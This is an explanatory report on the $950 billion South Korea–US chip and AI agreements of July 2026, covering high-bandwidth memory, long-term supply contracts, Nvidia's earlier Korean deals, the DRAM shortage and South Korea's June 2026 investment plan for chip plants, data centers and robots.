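# The $950 billion South Korea–US chip and AI agreements of July 2026

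## The companies, the chips and the kinds of agreement involved

On July 24, 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, hosted a summit on artificial intelligence in San Francisco, where his office announced that Korean and US companies would pursue $950 billion of cooperation in computer chips over five years. SK Group, a Korean conglomerate, plans to sell $750 billion of memory chips to Nvidia and other technology companies. The other $200 billion comes from a memorandum that Samsung Electronics signed with the US chip designer Broadcom, covering memory chips and chip manufacturing. The companies also announced agreements on data centers, robots and software. The Korea Herald's *San Francisco visit turns Lee’s three flagship megaprojects into global investment* gives the chip figures presented by Lee's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, who converted the total to 1,375 trillion won. Some Korean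 reports, including *국내 기업·글로벌 빅테크, 9500억달러 AI 반도체 협력 추진한다* (유, 2026), gave about 1,391 trillion won because they used an exchange rate of roughly 1,464 won to the dollar instead of 1,447.

### Why AI processors need so much memory

An AI accelerator is a processor built for AI work, which is mostly multiplying and adding. Many of the numbers involved are the model's parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. The processor can hold only a tiny share of these on its own silicon, so it has to fetch the rest from memory chips, called DRAM, each time it needs them.

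Fetching data from memory is often the slow part. Suppose a chatbot's parameters fill 100 gigabytes and the processor has to read them all for each word of an answer. If the memory delivers one terabyte a second, each pass takes a tenth of a second, so the user gets at most ten words a second. Doubling the processor's arithmetic speed wouldn't help, because the processor would spend more time waiting for data. Operators partly get around this by using each fetch to answer many users at once, but each user's conversation also takes up memory, so they then need more of it.

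High-bandwidth memory (HBM) connects to the processor through many more data lines than an ordinary server memory module, which has 64. To make HBM, a manufacturer grinds DRAM chips very thin, stacks eight, twelve or sixteen of them, and joins the layers through thousands of tiny vertical connections. The stack sits right beside the processor on a shared base. The short distance and extremely fine wiring make room for 2,048 lines per stack in HBM4, the generation used in Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing systems. One HBM4 stack delivers about two terabytes a second, so eight would transfer the 100 gigabytes in about six milliseconds.

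Three companies dominate DRAM, and the same three make HBM4: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. There are so few partly because stacking multiplies errors. If each of twelve layers has a 98 percent chance of working, only about 78 percent of finished stacks work, and one bad layer can waste eleven good ones. The bottom layer is a logic chip that manages data moving in and out of the stack, so a memory maker also needs access to advanced logic manufacturing. Samsung's HBM4, which went into mass production in February 2026, has a base layer made with a 4-nanometer process (Nam, 2026, *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms*). Each buyer also has to test the memory with its own processor before ordering in quantity. When Micron (2026) reported its results in June, it was shipping HBM4 in high volume for one lead customer's platform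 and still sending qualification samples to others.

Money alone can't speed up memory production much either. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* that cleanrooms take years to build, the manufacturing processes are among the hardest in the industry, and skilled labor is short. Micron expects the first wafers from its new Idaho factory in mid-2027 and a second factory there to start operating in late 2028. Meanwhile, buyers are bidding for the existing supply. Micron's average DRAM price rose by about 60 percent in one quarter, and its quarterly revenue reached $41.5 billion, up from $9.3 billion a year earlier. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya that memory accounts for roughly 35 percent of capital spending on AI infrastructure.

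### Foundries, GPUs and custom chips

The memory makers design and manufacture their own chips. For most advanced processors, one company designs the chip and another, called a foundry, makes it. The designer sends the foundry a set of files that describe, layer by layer, billions of transistors and the wiring between them. The foundry prints the layers onto silicon wafers with light, etches and fills them over several months, and tests the result. The chip is then packaged, which for an AI accelerator means mounting the processor and its HBM stacks together on one base. Foundries name their processes in nanometers. These numbers once gave the size of something on the chip, but they are now labels for successive generations, with smaller numbers for newer ones.

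An advanced factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and few chip designers could fill one with their own orders, so they share. Taiwan's TSMC is by far the largest foundry, and Samsung has long been a distant second. Unlike TSMC, Samsung has its own memory business, so it can offer to make a customer's processor, supply the HBM and package the chips.

Nvidia and Broadcom both design chips without owning factories. Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a processor originally used for video games. Customers can program it for almost any AI task using software Nvidia has developed over many years. Broadcom helps cloud companies design custom chips that do little besides the few kinds of calculation those companies run on an enormous scale. Google's TPU is the best-known example. A custom chip is less flexible than a GPU and requires the customer to write more of its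 own software, but the customer hopes to get more computing per dollar and per watt.

Whether GPUs or custom chips do better over the next five years matters a great deal to Nvidia and Broadcom but less to memory makers, because both kinds of accelerator need HBM. But Nam says customers who want their own accelerator increasingly want memory adapted to it, which favors suppliers that can customize it.

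### Who the companies are

SK, Samsung and Hyundai are chaebol, the family-led conglomerates that dominate Korean industry. Each is a group of separate companies under common influence, so it matters which company signs an agreement. For instance, SK hynix supplies the chips in the $750 billion attributed to SK Group, while SK Telecom builds data centers.

| Company | Business | Part in the July 2026 agreements |
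|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Memory chips | Would sell memory to Nvidia, Microsoft and others |
| SK Telecom | Mobile network operator that also builds AI data centers | Would buy Nvidia systems and develop a data center with Anthropic |
| Samsung Electronics | Memory chips, a foundry, phones and appliances | Would sell memory and chip manufacturing to Broadcom |
| Samsung SDS | Samsung's business software and IT services company | Helps Korean companies adopt Anthropic's models |
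| Naver | South Korea's leading internet portal, with its own data centers | Would buy Nvidia GPUs, and takes investment from Nvidia |
| Hyundai Motor Group | Cars and robots | Develops a robot platform with Nvidia |
| Nvidia | GPUs and complete AI computing systems | Would buy memory, sell systems and invest in Naver |
| Broadcom | Custom AI accelerators and networking chips | Would buy memory and manufacturing from Samsung |
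| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | Would buy memory for its data centers |
| Anthropic | Developer of the Claude AI models | Would invest in a Korean data center, and supplies Claude to businesses |
| OpenAI | Developer of ChatGPT | Took part in the summit |
| Brookfield | Canadian investment manager | Would help to fund Naver's data centers |

Nvidia is both a customer and a supplier in these agreements. It would buy memory from SK hynix, build it into Vera Rubin systems, and sell some of those systems to SK hynix's sister company, SK Telecom. It would also invest in Naver, which buys its GPUs.

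OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared on stage with the others, but none of the six agreements on the science ministry's list of those signed around the summit is with OpenAI. The list is reproduced in *샌프란시스코서 글로벌 AI 투자 이니셔티브…9500억 달러 반도체 협력* (서, 2026). OpenAI still matters to Korean chipmakers. *Is the memory shortage intentional*, from Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, cites reports in October 2025 that OpenAI alone planned to take up to 40 percent of the world's DRAM supply, or 900,000 wafers a month, for its Stargate data centers. A plan that large helps explain why other buyers began looking for supply years ahead.

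### From memorandum to supply contract

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a signed outline of what the parties would like to do together. A letter of intent tends to come later and be more specific, setting out the main terms of a deal the parties expect to make. Neither normally obliges anyone to buy or sell anything, but either can contain binding clauses, for example on confidentiality. In a dispute, the wording matters more than the title. People also use the titles loosely. NVIDIA (2026) describes what it signed with SK Group in July as letters of intent, while The Korea Herald calls the same arrangement a memorandum in a photo caption.

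A supply contract obliges the seller to deliver and the buyer to pay, but how strongly it binds them depends on its terms. This matters especially in memory chips, where prices repeatedly rise, manufacturers build too much, and the oversupply makes prices collapse. A buyer who agreed a year earlier to take a set quantity at a set price then has a strong reason to back out, and a loose contract lets it. Memory makers traditionally sold on terms of a year or less. During the present shortage they have moved to contracts of three to five years and have tried to make them harder to leave.

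Suppose, for example, that a buyer commits to 1,000 units of memory a year, at the market price but never below $60 or above $100 a unit, and pays a deposit in advance. If the market price falls to $40, the buyer still pays $60, and if it rises to $150, the buyer pays only $100. If the buyer needs only 700 units, it still pays for 1,000, an arrangement known as take-or-pay. If it abandons the contract, the seller keeps the deposit. Removing any one of the fixed volume, the price floor or the deposit would make the contract considerably weaker, even if its headline value stayed the same.

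Micron's recent contracts have all of these features and are useful for comparison because the company has described them to its investors. According to Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), they differ from earlier long-term agreements in having specific commitments over several years. Lichtenberg reports that Micron had signed 16 by June, running from 2026 through 2030. The price ceiling is roughly the market price of spring 2026. Management says the floor would still give Micron a higher gross margin than its best quarter in any earlier cycle. Customers have provided $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay, as security for their commitments. A research note from S&P Global (2026) adds that the $100 billion Micron disclosed for the agreements is the minimum revenue it could enforce under them, and any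 further sales would be additional. The customers' security equals 22 percent of that minimum.

Less is public about the Korean companies' terms, and most of it comes from unnamed industry sources in the Korean press. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Deepen LTAs as Buyers Pay Premiums to Secure Supply* (2026) relays a report that SK hynix was asking Microsoft and Google to accept a minimum price and to pay 10 to 30 percent of a contract's value in advance, up from a norm of less than 5 percent. The supplier can keep the advance if the buyer fails to take the agreed volume. SK hynix has also reportedly dropped the price ceiling, which would let it gain in full from any further price rise, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Removes Price Cap in Memory Long-Term Agreements* (2026). If so, its contracts favor the seller more than Micron's do. The same article reports that Micron's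 price band covers existing products and that the parties negotiate prices for next-generation products, including HBM, separately, so even a firm five-year memory contract, including a Korean one, may not settle the price of the most important chip.

Buyers accept these terms mainly because the alternative could be having no chips. Analysts cited by TrendForce expected customers to pay a premium for guaranteed supply, and those without a contract to pay even more for whatever was left. Sellers give something up too, since they may miss part of a price rise, and a promise to keep making an older product ties up capacity that could have gone to a more profitable one. Han Dong-hee, an analyst at SK Securities, called the arrangement "mutual hostage-taking", as quoted in The Star's *AI rewrites the rules of memory chip sales* (2026).

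### Why data centers come in gigawatts

An AI data center, which Nvidia calls an "AI factory", is a building or group of buildings full of accelerators. Electric power is a better guide to its size than floor area, which reveals little about what is inside, or the number of chips, which goes out of date as each new generation does more work than the last. Power also often limits construction. The builder needs a grid connection, substations and enough cooling to remove the heat that nearly all of the electricity turns into, and these can take longer to arrange than the chips take to arrive.

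One gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. NVIDIA says 200 megawatts at one of Naver's sites corresponds to roughly 100,000 GPUs, or 2 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of everything else that draws power there. Kim's figures for all the data center plans at the summit, about 5 gigawatts and 2 million GPUs, work out to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. At these rates, a gigawatt would power about 400,000 to 500,000 current GPUs.

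A site's capacity in gigawatts is the most power it can draw at any moment. Companies often announce the full figure years before they can use it, then build in stages. Running at full load all year, 5 gigawatts of capacity would use about 44 terawatt-hours, compared with the roughly 550 that South Korea as a whole uses annually.

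## Nvidia's agreements in South Korea before the summit, October 2025 to June 2026

Much of what Nvidia and its Korean partners announced in San Francisco built on plans they had already made public. The large GPU purchases date from October 2025. The memory partnership with SK hynix and the biggest data center plans date from early June 2026, about seven weeks before the summit.

### The 260,000 GPUs of October 2025

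On October 31, 2025, NVIDIA (2025) announced that the Korean government and four companies would add more than 260,000 of its GPUs. Naver planned to take over 60,000, and the government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai about 50,000 each. The announcement came during the annual summit of APEC, a Pacific forum for economic cooperation, in Gyeongju, South Korea.

The government wanted its share for sovereign AI, meaning computing and models that the country controls itself. Three Korean cloud providers, Naver, NHN Cloud and Kakao, would install the first 13,000 GPUs, and the government would add the rest over several years. Research institutes, startups and AI companies could then use them. NVIDIA gave the total as "over 50,000" at the top of its announcement and "up to 50,000" further down.

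Samsung planned to use its GPUs mainly to improve its chipmaking, for example by simulating production lines in software. Hyundai planned to use its GPUs to train the AI in cars and factories, alongside an investment of about $3 billion in physical AI, which includes robots and self-driving vehicles. Naver planned models for particular industries, such as shipbuilding. SK would use its GPUs within the group and rent them to outside customers. In a separate announcement about SK, NVIDIA (2025) said that the first phase of SK's data center was planned for completion in late 2027 and that the two companies were developing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) together.

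Nvidia didn't disclose the financial terms, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Forges AI Deals With South Korea’s Biggest Companies* (2025). Nvidia's figures for Naver imply 2 kilowatts per GPU, and at that rate 260,000 GPUs would need roughly half a gigawatt. That number of GPUs is about an eighth as many as the 2 million in Kim Yong-beom's figures for the July data center plans.

### Jensen Huang's visit in June 2026

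Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, in Taiwan on June 1, 2026, and they agreed to cooperate across all of SK Group, Digital Today's *SKT to build gigawatt scale AI factory with Nvidia* reports. Huang then visited Seoul from June 5 to June 9. He met with more than nine companies, including Samsung, Hyundai, SK, LG, Naver and Doosan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jensen Huang Builds 'Team NVIDIA' in Korea*. He told reporters that a main purpose of the trip was to prepare Nvidia's suppliers for a busy second half of the year, with Vera Rubin already in full production, according to NVIDIA's *Seoul Purpose*.

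Most of the announcements came on June 8, Seoul time. Nvidia and its partners again did not disclose the value of the deals, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia clinches deals with South Korean giants including SK Group* (2026). However, Yoo (2026), in *Jensen Huang*, quotes Huang as saying that day that he had brought "hundreds of billions of dollars in potential business" to South Korea, with SK hynix and SK Telecom as the main examples. July's SK figure of more than $500 billion was therefore less surprising than it might seem.

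SK hynix and Nvidia agreed to a multiyear partnership to develop memory for four Nvidia product lines: Vera Rubin, the Vera central processor, personal computers built on the RTX Spark chip, and the Jetson Thor computer for robots (NVIDIA, 2026). Only Vera Rubin is mainly a market for HBM. Vera processors and Jetson Thor use low-power DRAM, which memory makers originally developed for phones, so the partnership extended well beyond the stacked memory for which SK hynix is best known. The companies would also use Nvidia's software to simulate chip designs and run SK hynix's factories, although they had announced much of that work in October.

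In June, Nvidia said its agreement with SK hynix "supports supply" of advanced memory, given the memory's long development cycles, but it gave no quantity, price or number of years. Huang also discussed the next generation of HBM with Samsung during the visit, so SK hynix was not the only candidate to supply Nvidia. In July, NVIDIA (2026) called its new memory agreement with SK hynix a follow-up to the June agreement.

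SK Telecom planned a "gigawatt-scale" group of AI data centers in Korea, with the first to open in 2027, according to NVIDIA (2026). The data centers would follow DSX, Nvidia's standard design, which covers the building, software and chips. SK Telecom would sell the computing power to Korean companies and, later, to customers elsewhere in Asia. By the summit, Nvidia was describing the plan as 2 gigawatts. Nvidia has not made clear whether the first site is separate from SK's 50,000-GPU data center, whose first phase is also due in 2027, so adding the two could count some GPUs twice.

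Some of NVIDIA's June announcements were not new. For example, it said SK Telecom would become one of its cloud partners, but it had already listed the company as one in October.

Naver planned to start well below a gigawatt, expanding its data center in Sejong, a city south of Seoul, by an initial 55 megawatts (NVIDIA, 2026). That is enough for about 27,000 GPUs at 2 kilowatts each, less than half the number Naver had planned in October. Park (2026), in *Naver, Nvidia to build gigawatt-scale AI factory network*, adds that the 55 megawatts would start operating in 2027 and that Naver hoped to reach a gigawatt through several sites in Asia, the Middle East and Europe. The gigawatt was therefore a long-term aim, and not all of it would be in Korea. Naver was also building new versions of its language model, HyperCLOVA X, on Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra, so its "sovereign" AI would evidently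 still use a good deal of American technology.

Doosan, a conglomerate that makes robots, construction machinery and power equipment, had the least definite agreement. Its robot business was already building Nvidia's simulation software and Jetson Thor into its products. Nvidia described most of the rest as something to "explore", including making Bobcat construction machines more autonomous and using gas turbines, small nuclear reactors and fuel cells to power data centers. Doosan also makes copper clad laminate, a material used in circuit boards, and AI servers need high-grade versions of it. During the visit, LG announced plans for its own AI data center for robots, self-driving cars and cloud services.

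### The memory shortage

A year earlier, Nvidia would have had less reason to worry about its memory supply. Early in negotiations over 2026 prices for HBM3e, the generation before HBM4, buyers had more bargaining power than memory makers and obtained prices well below those of 2025, according to research firm TrendForce's analysis in I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. The market shifted in sellers' favor in the third quarter of 2025, as cloud companies installed more AI servers than expected and began stocking up on ordinary server memory as well.

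The table shows how quickly prices then rose. "Conventional" DRAM is all DRAM except HBM, and contract prices are the prices large buyers negotiate with memory makers. The 2025 figures are TrendForce's, as reported in I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), except second-quarter revenue, which comes from TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*.

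| Quarter | Change in conventional DRAM contract prices from the previous quarter | DRAM industry revenue, including HBM |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | Up 45–50% | $53.6 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Up 93–98% | $97 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Up 58–63% (forecast) | $154.7 billion |

If the second-quarter forecast was right, memory prices roughly tripled in the first half of 2026 and by June were four to five times their level of the previous summer. This is plausible because revenue nearly tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while the amount of memory shipped grew only modestly in the second quarter.

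HBM prices didn't rise with other prices because memory makers set them once a year, and the low prices negotiated in 2025 still applied. This was a problem for Nvidia because the memory it needed most was becoming less attractive to make.

The reason is that HBM needs much more silicon per gigabyte than conventional DRAM. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM took about 18 percent of the three big makers' DRAM wafers at the end of 2025 but provided only about 8 percent of the memory capacity they supplied. On those figures, a wafer of HBM holds about 40 percent as much memory as a wafer of conventional DRAM, so HBM has to sell for about two and a half times as much per gigabyte to earn the same revenue per wafer. HBM3e used to sell for well above that, at four to five times the price of DDR5, the standard server memory. TrendForce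 expected the ratio to fall to between one and two by the end of 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of 64-gigabyte DDR5 modules already earned more revenue than a wafer of HBM.

A memory maker could therefore earn more by moving wafers away from HBM. TrendForce expected suppliers to base their HBM output on the price they could get, and forecast that contract prices would be several times higher in 2027. Negotiations over HBM4 for 2027 were under way in the second quarter of 2026, when Huang visited Seoul. Nvidia also expected to need more HBM. Rubin Ultra, its planned product for 2027, would have 384 gigabytes per GPU. Makers of custom AI chips, such as Google, were also using more HBM.

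SK hynix had its own reasons to want better terms for HBM, which makes up a larger share of its shipments than of its rivals'. Its DRAM revenue grew by 38 percent in the second quarter, compared with 63 percent at Samsung and 66 percent at Micron. The company was still highly profitable, with an operating margin of 72 percent in the first quarter, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix forecasts prolonged chip supercycle with supply constraints to persist* reports. On its first-quarter earnings call in April, SK hynix said that customers' demand for HBM over the next three years already far exceeded what it could make. Park Joon-deok, who heads its DRAM marketing, said that "customers are prioritizing volume over price", according to The Investor's *Chipmaker smashes Q1 records, upbeat on memory upcycle outlook*. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reports 5x 1Q26 Profit Surge* (2026) reports that the company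 also warned it would struggle to meet every request for a long-term agreement.

TrendForce noted on July 9 that US cloud companies' stocks of DRAM had grown during the second quarter because a shortage of central processors was delaying server assembly. The companies kept buying because they expected server memory to be short in 2027 as well. PC and smartphone makers, meanwhile, were reaching the limit of what they could pay. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), from early July, forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise 13 to 18 percent in the third quarter. When the summit opened, memory was still scarce and prices were still rising, but much more slowly than in the spring.

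### How long a new chip plant takes

SK hynix's first plant in Yongin, south of Seoul, helps explain why supply couldn't catch up quickly. The company broke ground on February 24, 2025, with a target of May 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Breaks Ground on Phase 1 Fab at Yongin Cluster*. It later moved the opening of the first cleanroom up to February 2027. Even on the faster schedule, the first of six cleanrooms would open two years after groundbreaking.

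The company's M15X plant in Cheongju took about as long. SK hynix began moving equipment into the plant in October 2025 after two years of construction, according to The Asia Business Daily. It planned to start processing wafers there in February 2026, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SK Hynix speeds up new chip fab opening to meet memory demand* (2026). At that pace, and with wafers taking months to process, a plant begun in June 2026 would probably sell its first chips in the second half of 2028 or later. Until then, memory makers would have to add output mostly by switching existing lines to newer processes that fit more memory on each wafer.

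The sellers wanted commitments too because new plants cost so much. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix invests $15.1B to build first fab plant* puts the cost of the first Yongin plant, with all its equipment, at about 150 trillion won (roughly $100 billion). SK hynix has to spend much of that before it knows what memory will sell for when the plant is full. Long-term agreements shift part of this risk to customers. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) reported in March that DRAM makers were negotiating such agreements partly to support future expansion.

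### What Nvidia and its partners had announced by June 30, 2026

The main additions to SK's plans in July were letters of intent and a value of more than $500 billion, where no price had been public before. Naver's plans gained outside investors and a 200-megawatt project, the next stage after the 55 megawatts. The table shows Nvidia's Korean plans before these additions, excluding the government's own investment plan of June 29.

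| Partner | Announced | Plan | Size and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean government | October 2025 | GPUs for sovereign AI | About 50,000 GPUs over several years, starting with 13,000 |
| Samsung | October 2025 | AI data center for chipmaking and other products | Over 50,000 GPUs |
| Hyundai | October 2025 | AI data center for vehicles and factories | 50,000 GPUs, with about $3 billion of investment in physical AI |
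| SK Group | October 2025 | AI data center for its own companies and outside customers | Over 50,000 GPUs, first phase by late 2027 |
| SK hynix | June 2026 | Joint development and supply of memory for four product lines | Several years, with no public price or volume |
| SK Telecom | June 2026 | AI data centers in Korea | "Gigawatt-scale", first site in 2027 |
| Naver | October 2025 and June 2026 | GPUs, then a larger data center in Sejong | Over 60,000 GPUs; 55 megawatts in 2027, a gigawatt eventually |
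| LG | June 2026 | AI data center for robots, self-driving cars and cloud services | No public figures |
| Doosan | June 2026 | Robot software, and possible work on construction machines and power equipment | No public figures |

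## South Korea's investment plan of June 2026 and the goal of a top-three place in AI

On June 29, 2026, about three weeks after Jensen Huang left Seoul, President Lee Jae Myung presented a plan to build chip plants, AI data centers and robots across South Korea. His government calls these the three megaprojects. The chairmen of Samsung Electronics and SK Group, Lee Jae-yong and Chey Tae-won, appeared with him at the presidential office and announced much of the spending, since most of it would come from their companies.

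The government had already announced a 700 trillion won program for chips alone in December 2025, according to *Korea unveils $534 bil. plan to lead global chip race* (2025). The June plan is broader because Lee wants its three parts to support one another. Factories would produce data, data centers would use it to train AI, and the AI would run factory equipment and robots, according to Caixin Global's *South Korea bets on chips and AI in sweeping industrial push* (2026).

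### Chip plants

The biggest new item is a group of four memory plants in the southwest, two for Samsung and two for SK hynix. Each company would spend 400 trillion won. The combined 800 trillion won is about $519 billion (Yi, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix pledge $519 bil. for southwestern chip hub*), more than the government's annual budget of about 728 trillion won (Bae, 2026, *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions*). Samsung's chairman named the city of Gwangju as the leading candidate for his company's plants. Chey gave no location that day (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Key facts on South Korea’s three chip and AI ‘mega projects’*), but The Korea Times' *Lee says mega development projects are for future, not approval ratings* (2026) later placed SK hynix's two plants in the surrounding Jeolla provinces.

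Neither company has made a final commitment. SK hynix said it would spend in stages, depending on demand and board approval. In its regulatory filing, *Future Business·Management Plan* (2026), Samsung called its investment plan a "guideline for reference" that could change with the market, and left the date of the board's decision blank.

The government also wants to double DRAM production capacity within five years, a target that 新浪网's *韩国拟2035年建成18.4GW AI数据中心容量，并计划未来5年将DRAM产能翻番* (2026) attributes to the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan. The southwestern plants will probably contribute little to that increase. SK hynix's recent plants took about two years, but the company had already prepared their sites. Developing a new industrial complex in South Korea has taken more than ten years, according to Bae, and the government hopes to cut that by more than half. Even if it succeeds, a complex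 begun in 2026 might not be ready until about 2031, when the five years end.

Doubling capacity by then depends mainly on the clusters already under construction south of Seoul, in Yongin and Pyeongtaek. The government promised to speed these up with faster grid connections and water projects. According to the accounting firm Samil PwC's *Q&A로 보는 ‘3대 메가프로젝트’* (2026), SK hynix now plans to finish its fourth Yongin plant by 2033 instead of 2045, and Samsung would finish its last plant there seven years earlier than planned. SK hynix's new date is also too late for the five-year target.

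Other regions would get different parts of the industry. The companies would put 81 trillion won into packaging HBM in Chungcheong, the region between Seoul and the southwest. Samsung would spend 56 trillion won of that on plants in Cheonan and Onyang, leaving about 25 trillion for SK hynix. The southeast would concentrate on materials, parts and equipment, with Busan making chips that control electric power. The government would spend more than 30 trillion won over 15 years on developing new kinds of chips.

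### AI data centers

The two published capacity targets, 8.4 and 18.4 gigawatts, are the first phase and the total of the same plan. SK Group, Naver and GS Group, a conglomerate with large energy businesses, would build the first phase for about 550 trillion won. SK would then add 10 gigawatts by 2035. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon put the cost of both phases at over 1,000 trillion won, as quoted in Al Bawaba's *South Korea to invest $650 billion into AI data centers by 2035* (2026).

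The table uses Samil PwC's figures for each company.

| Company | First phase | By 2035 | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Group | 5 GW | 15 GW | Ulsan and other regions |
| GS Group | 2.4 GW | 2.4 GW | Donghae, on the east coast |
| Naver | 1 GW | 1 GW | Sejong and elsewhere |
| Total | 8.4 GW | 18.4 GW | |

The completion date for the first phase is less clear. Bae describes the phase as running through 2029. Samil PwC gives 2029 as the target year in one place but elsewhere says the data centers would start operating in stages from 2029. The later schedule is more plausible. Naver's next step was only 55 megawatts, due in 2027, so it would have to add nearly a gigawatt in about two years to meet the earlier schedule. Naver's own gigawatt target also included sites abroad, whereas the government's plan counts a full gigawatt in Korea.

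SK's choice of sites also looks unsettled. Samil PwC's summary puts all 5 gigawatts of SK's first phase in Ulsan, an industrial city in the southeast. But its map shows only 1 gigawatt there and 6 across four other regions, for a total of 7 gigawatts, which is more than the first phase.

The first phase's 8.4 gigawatts would be more than three times the 2.57-gigawatt capacity of all South Korea's existing data centers, most of which run ordinary servers and cloud services. At 2 to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, the first phase could power roughly 3.4 to 4.2 million GPUs, compared with the 260,000 that Nvidia and its partners announced in October 2025. Data centers drawing 18.4 gigawatts all year would use about 161 terawatt-hours, equal to nearly 30 percent of the country's current electricity use. In The Korea Times (2026), climate and energy minister Kim Sung-whan promised to deliver more than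 8 gigawatts to the data centers on time, which would roughly cover the first phase.

The first phase would cost about 65 trillion won ($42 billion) per gigawatt. That is far too much for buildings and cooling alone, so the figure almost certainly includes the computing equipment. Much of the money could therefore go to foreign chip companies. The government wants Korean AI chips and software to have priority in the data centers, according to the official account, *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026). But SK and Naver had both just agreed to build theirs around Nvidia's systems.

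### Physical AI

Physical AI has the most ambitious goals of the three projects and the least money. The government wants South Korea to lead the world in physical AI by 2030 and to be among the top three makers of AI robots. According to 凤凰网's *迄今为止最大胆举措”！李在明公布“三大超级项目* (2026), the government and companies would together invest 20 trillion won by 2030 under a separate manufacturing strategy. That is one-fortieth of the sum for the southwestern chip plants.

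South Korean factories use more industrial robots relative to their workforce than almost any others in the world, but Samil PwC notes that the country is weaker at designing robots and making their key parts. The government therefore plans a "robot foundry", a site for mass-producing robots, with a cluster of parts makers around it at Saemangeum, on the coast of North Jeolla Province. Investment from Hyundai Motor Group and others would serve as seed money. Companies would test industrial robots around Daegu, in the southeast, and Samsung plans a production line for humanoid robots in nearby Gumi.

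The government also plans "data factories" covering ten industries, where companies would record how machines and workers do particular jobs. Within three years, developers would use these records to train a Korean foundation model for robots, a general model that can be adapted to many tasks. Humanoids designed for ten industries would go on sale by 2028, and factories would receive more than 1,000 specialized robots a year.

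*대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트 브리핑*, a summary from Pusan National University (Lee, 2026), lists a further target of raising South Korea's share of humanoid robots from 1 to 20 percent. A thousand robots a year would reach that share only if the world market stayed very small, so the target depends on exports or on private demand well beyond the government's program. The summary also lists 42 trillion won of Hyundai investments in the southeast, but links them mainly to cars and future vehicles, so the figure isn't a good measure of spending on robots.

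### Why the totals differ so much

Reports of the plan's value ranged from $880 billion to more than $3 trillion. The totals differ mostly because some cover only the headline projects, while others include nearly everything Samsung and SK expect to invest in South Korea over many years.

| Published total | Value in won | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $880 billion | 1,350 trillion | The four southwestern chip plants (800 trillion) and the first phase of data centers (550 trillion) |
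| No dollar figure | 1,461 trillion | The same, plus HBM packaging (81 trillion) and chip research (30 trillion) |
| $2.73 trillion, or "over 4,000 trillion won" | About 4,200 trillion | Samsung's chip investment through 2040 (2,100 trillion) and SK's chip and data center plans (2,100 trillion) |
| €2.4 trillion | About 4,200 trillion | Apparently the same as the $2.73 trillion |
| $3.11 trillion, or "4,700 trillion won" | 4,755 trillion | All of Samsung's announced investment (2,655 trillion) and SK's plans (2,100 trillion) |

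*South Korea AI investment* (Dina, 2026) attributes the $880 billion total to Bloomberg. The chip plants and data centers account for all 1,350 trillion won of it, although some coverage describes the total as including robots. Samil PwC takes the 1,461 trillion won figure from the government's announcements. The presidential office's website lists a slightly higher total, 1,558 trillion won, but itemizes only the chip plants and data centers.

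The €2.4 trillion that the German newspaper Handelsblatt cited in a July comparison with Japan is almost certainly the June plan in euros, not a later increase. When Lee presented the plan, 1,000 trillion won was worth about €569 billion, according to taz's *Südkorea investiert in Chip-Industrie* (2026). At that rate, €2.4 trillion is about 4,200 trillion won, the same as the $2.73 trillion total. Lee also didn't announce a revision in July. In his San Francisco summit speech, the *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he still described the June plan as worth about 4,700 trillion won.

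That larger number includes a broader estimate of Samsung's spending. Samsung's filing gives 2,450 trillion won for 2026 to 2040, of which about 2,100 trillion is for chips. Argus Media's *S Korea’s Samsung, SK unveil $2.3 trillion chip plans* (2026) gives 2,655 trillion. Investments by sister companies in batteries, ships and circuit boards may explain part of the difference, but the chip figures don't match either. The filing lists 1,650 trillion won for Yongin and Samsung's existing chip sites, while Argus Media lists 2,030 trillion for clusters including Yongin and Pyeongtaek.

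Samil PwC warns that the totals for Samsung and SK include some investments they had already planned, and that the companies' lists overlap with the government's. The four southwestern plants, for example, are on both lists, so adding the 1,461 trillion to the 4,755 trillion would count them twice.

The larger totals also cover long periods. Samsung's total covers 15 years. Chey said SK would invest an average of more than 100 trillion won a year in South Korea over the next ten years. At close to that pace, SK would spend about half of its 2,100 trillion won total in a decade and would need until well into the 2040s to spend the rest.

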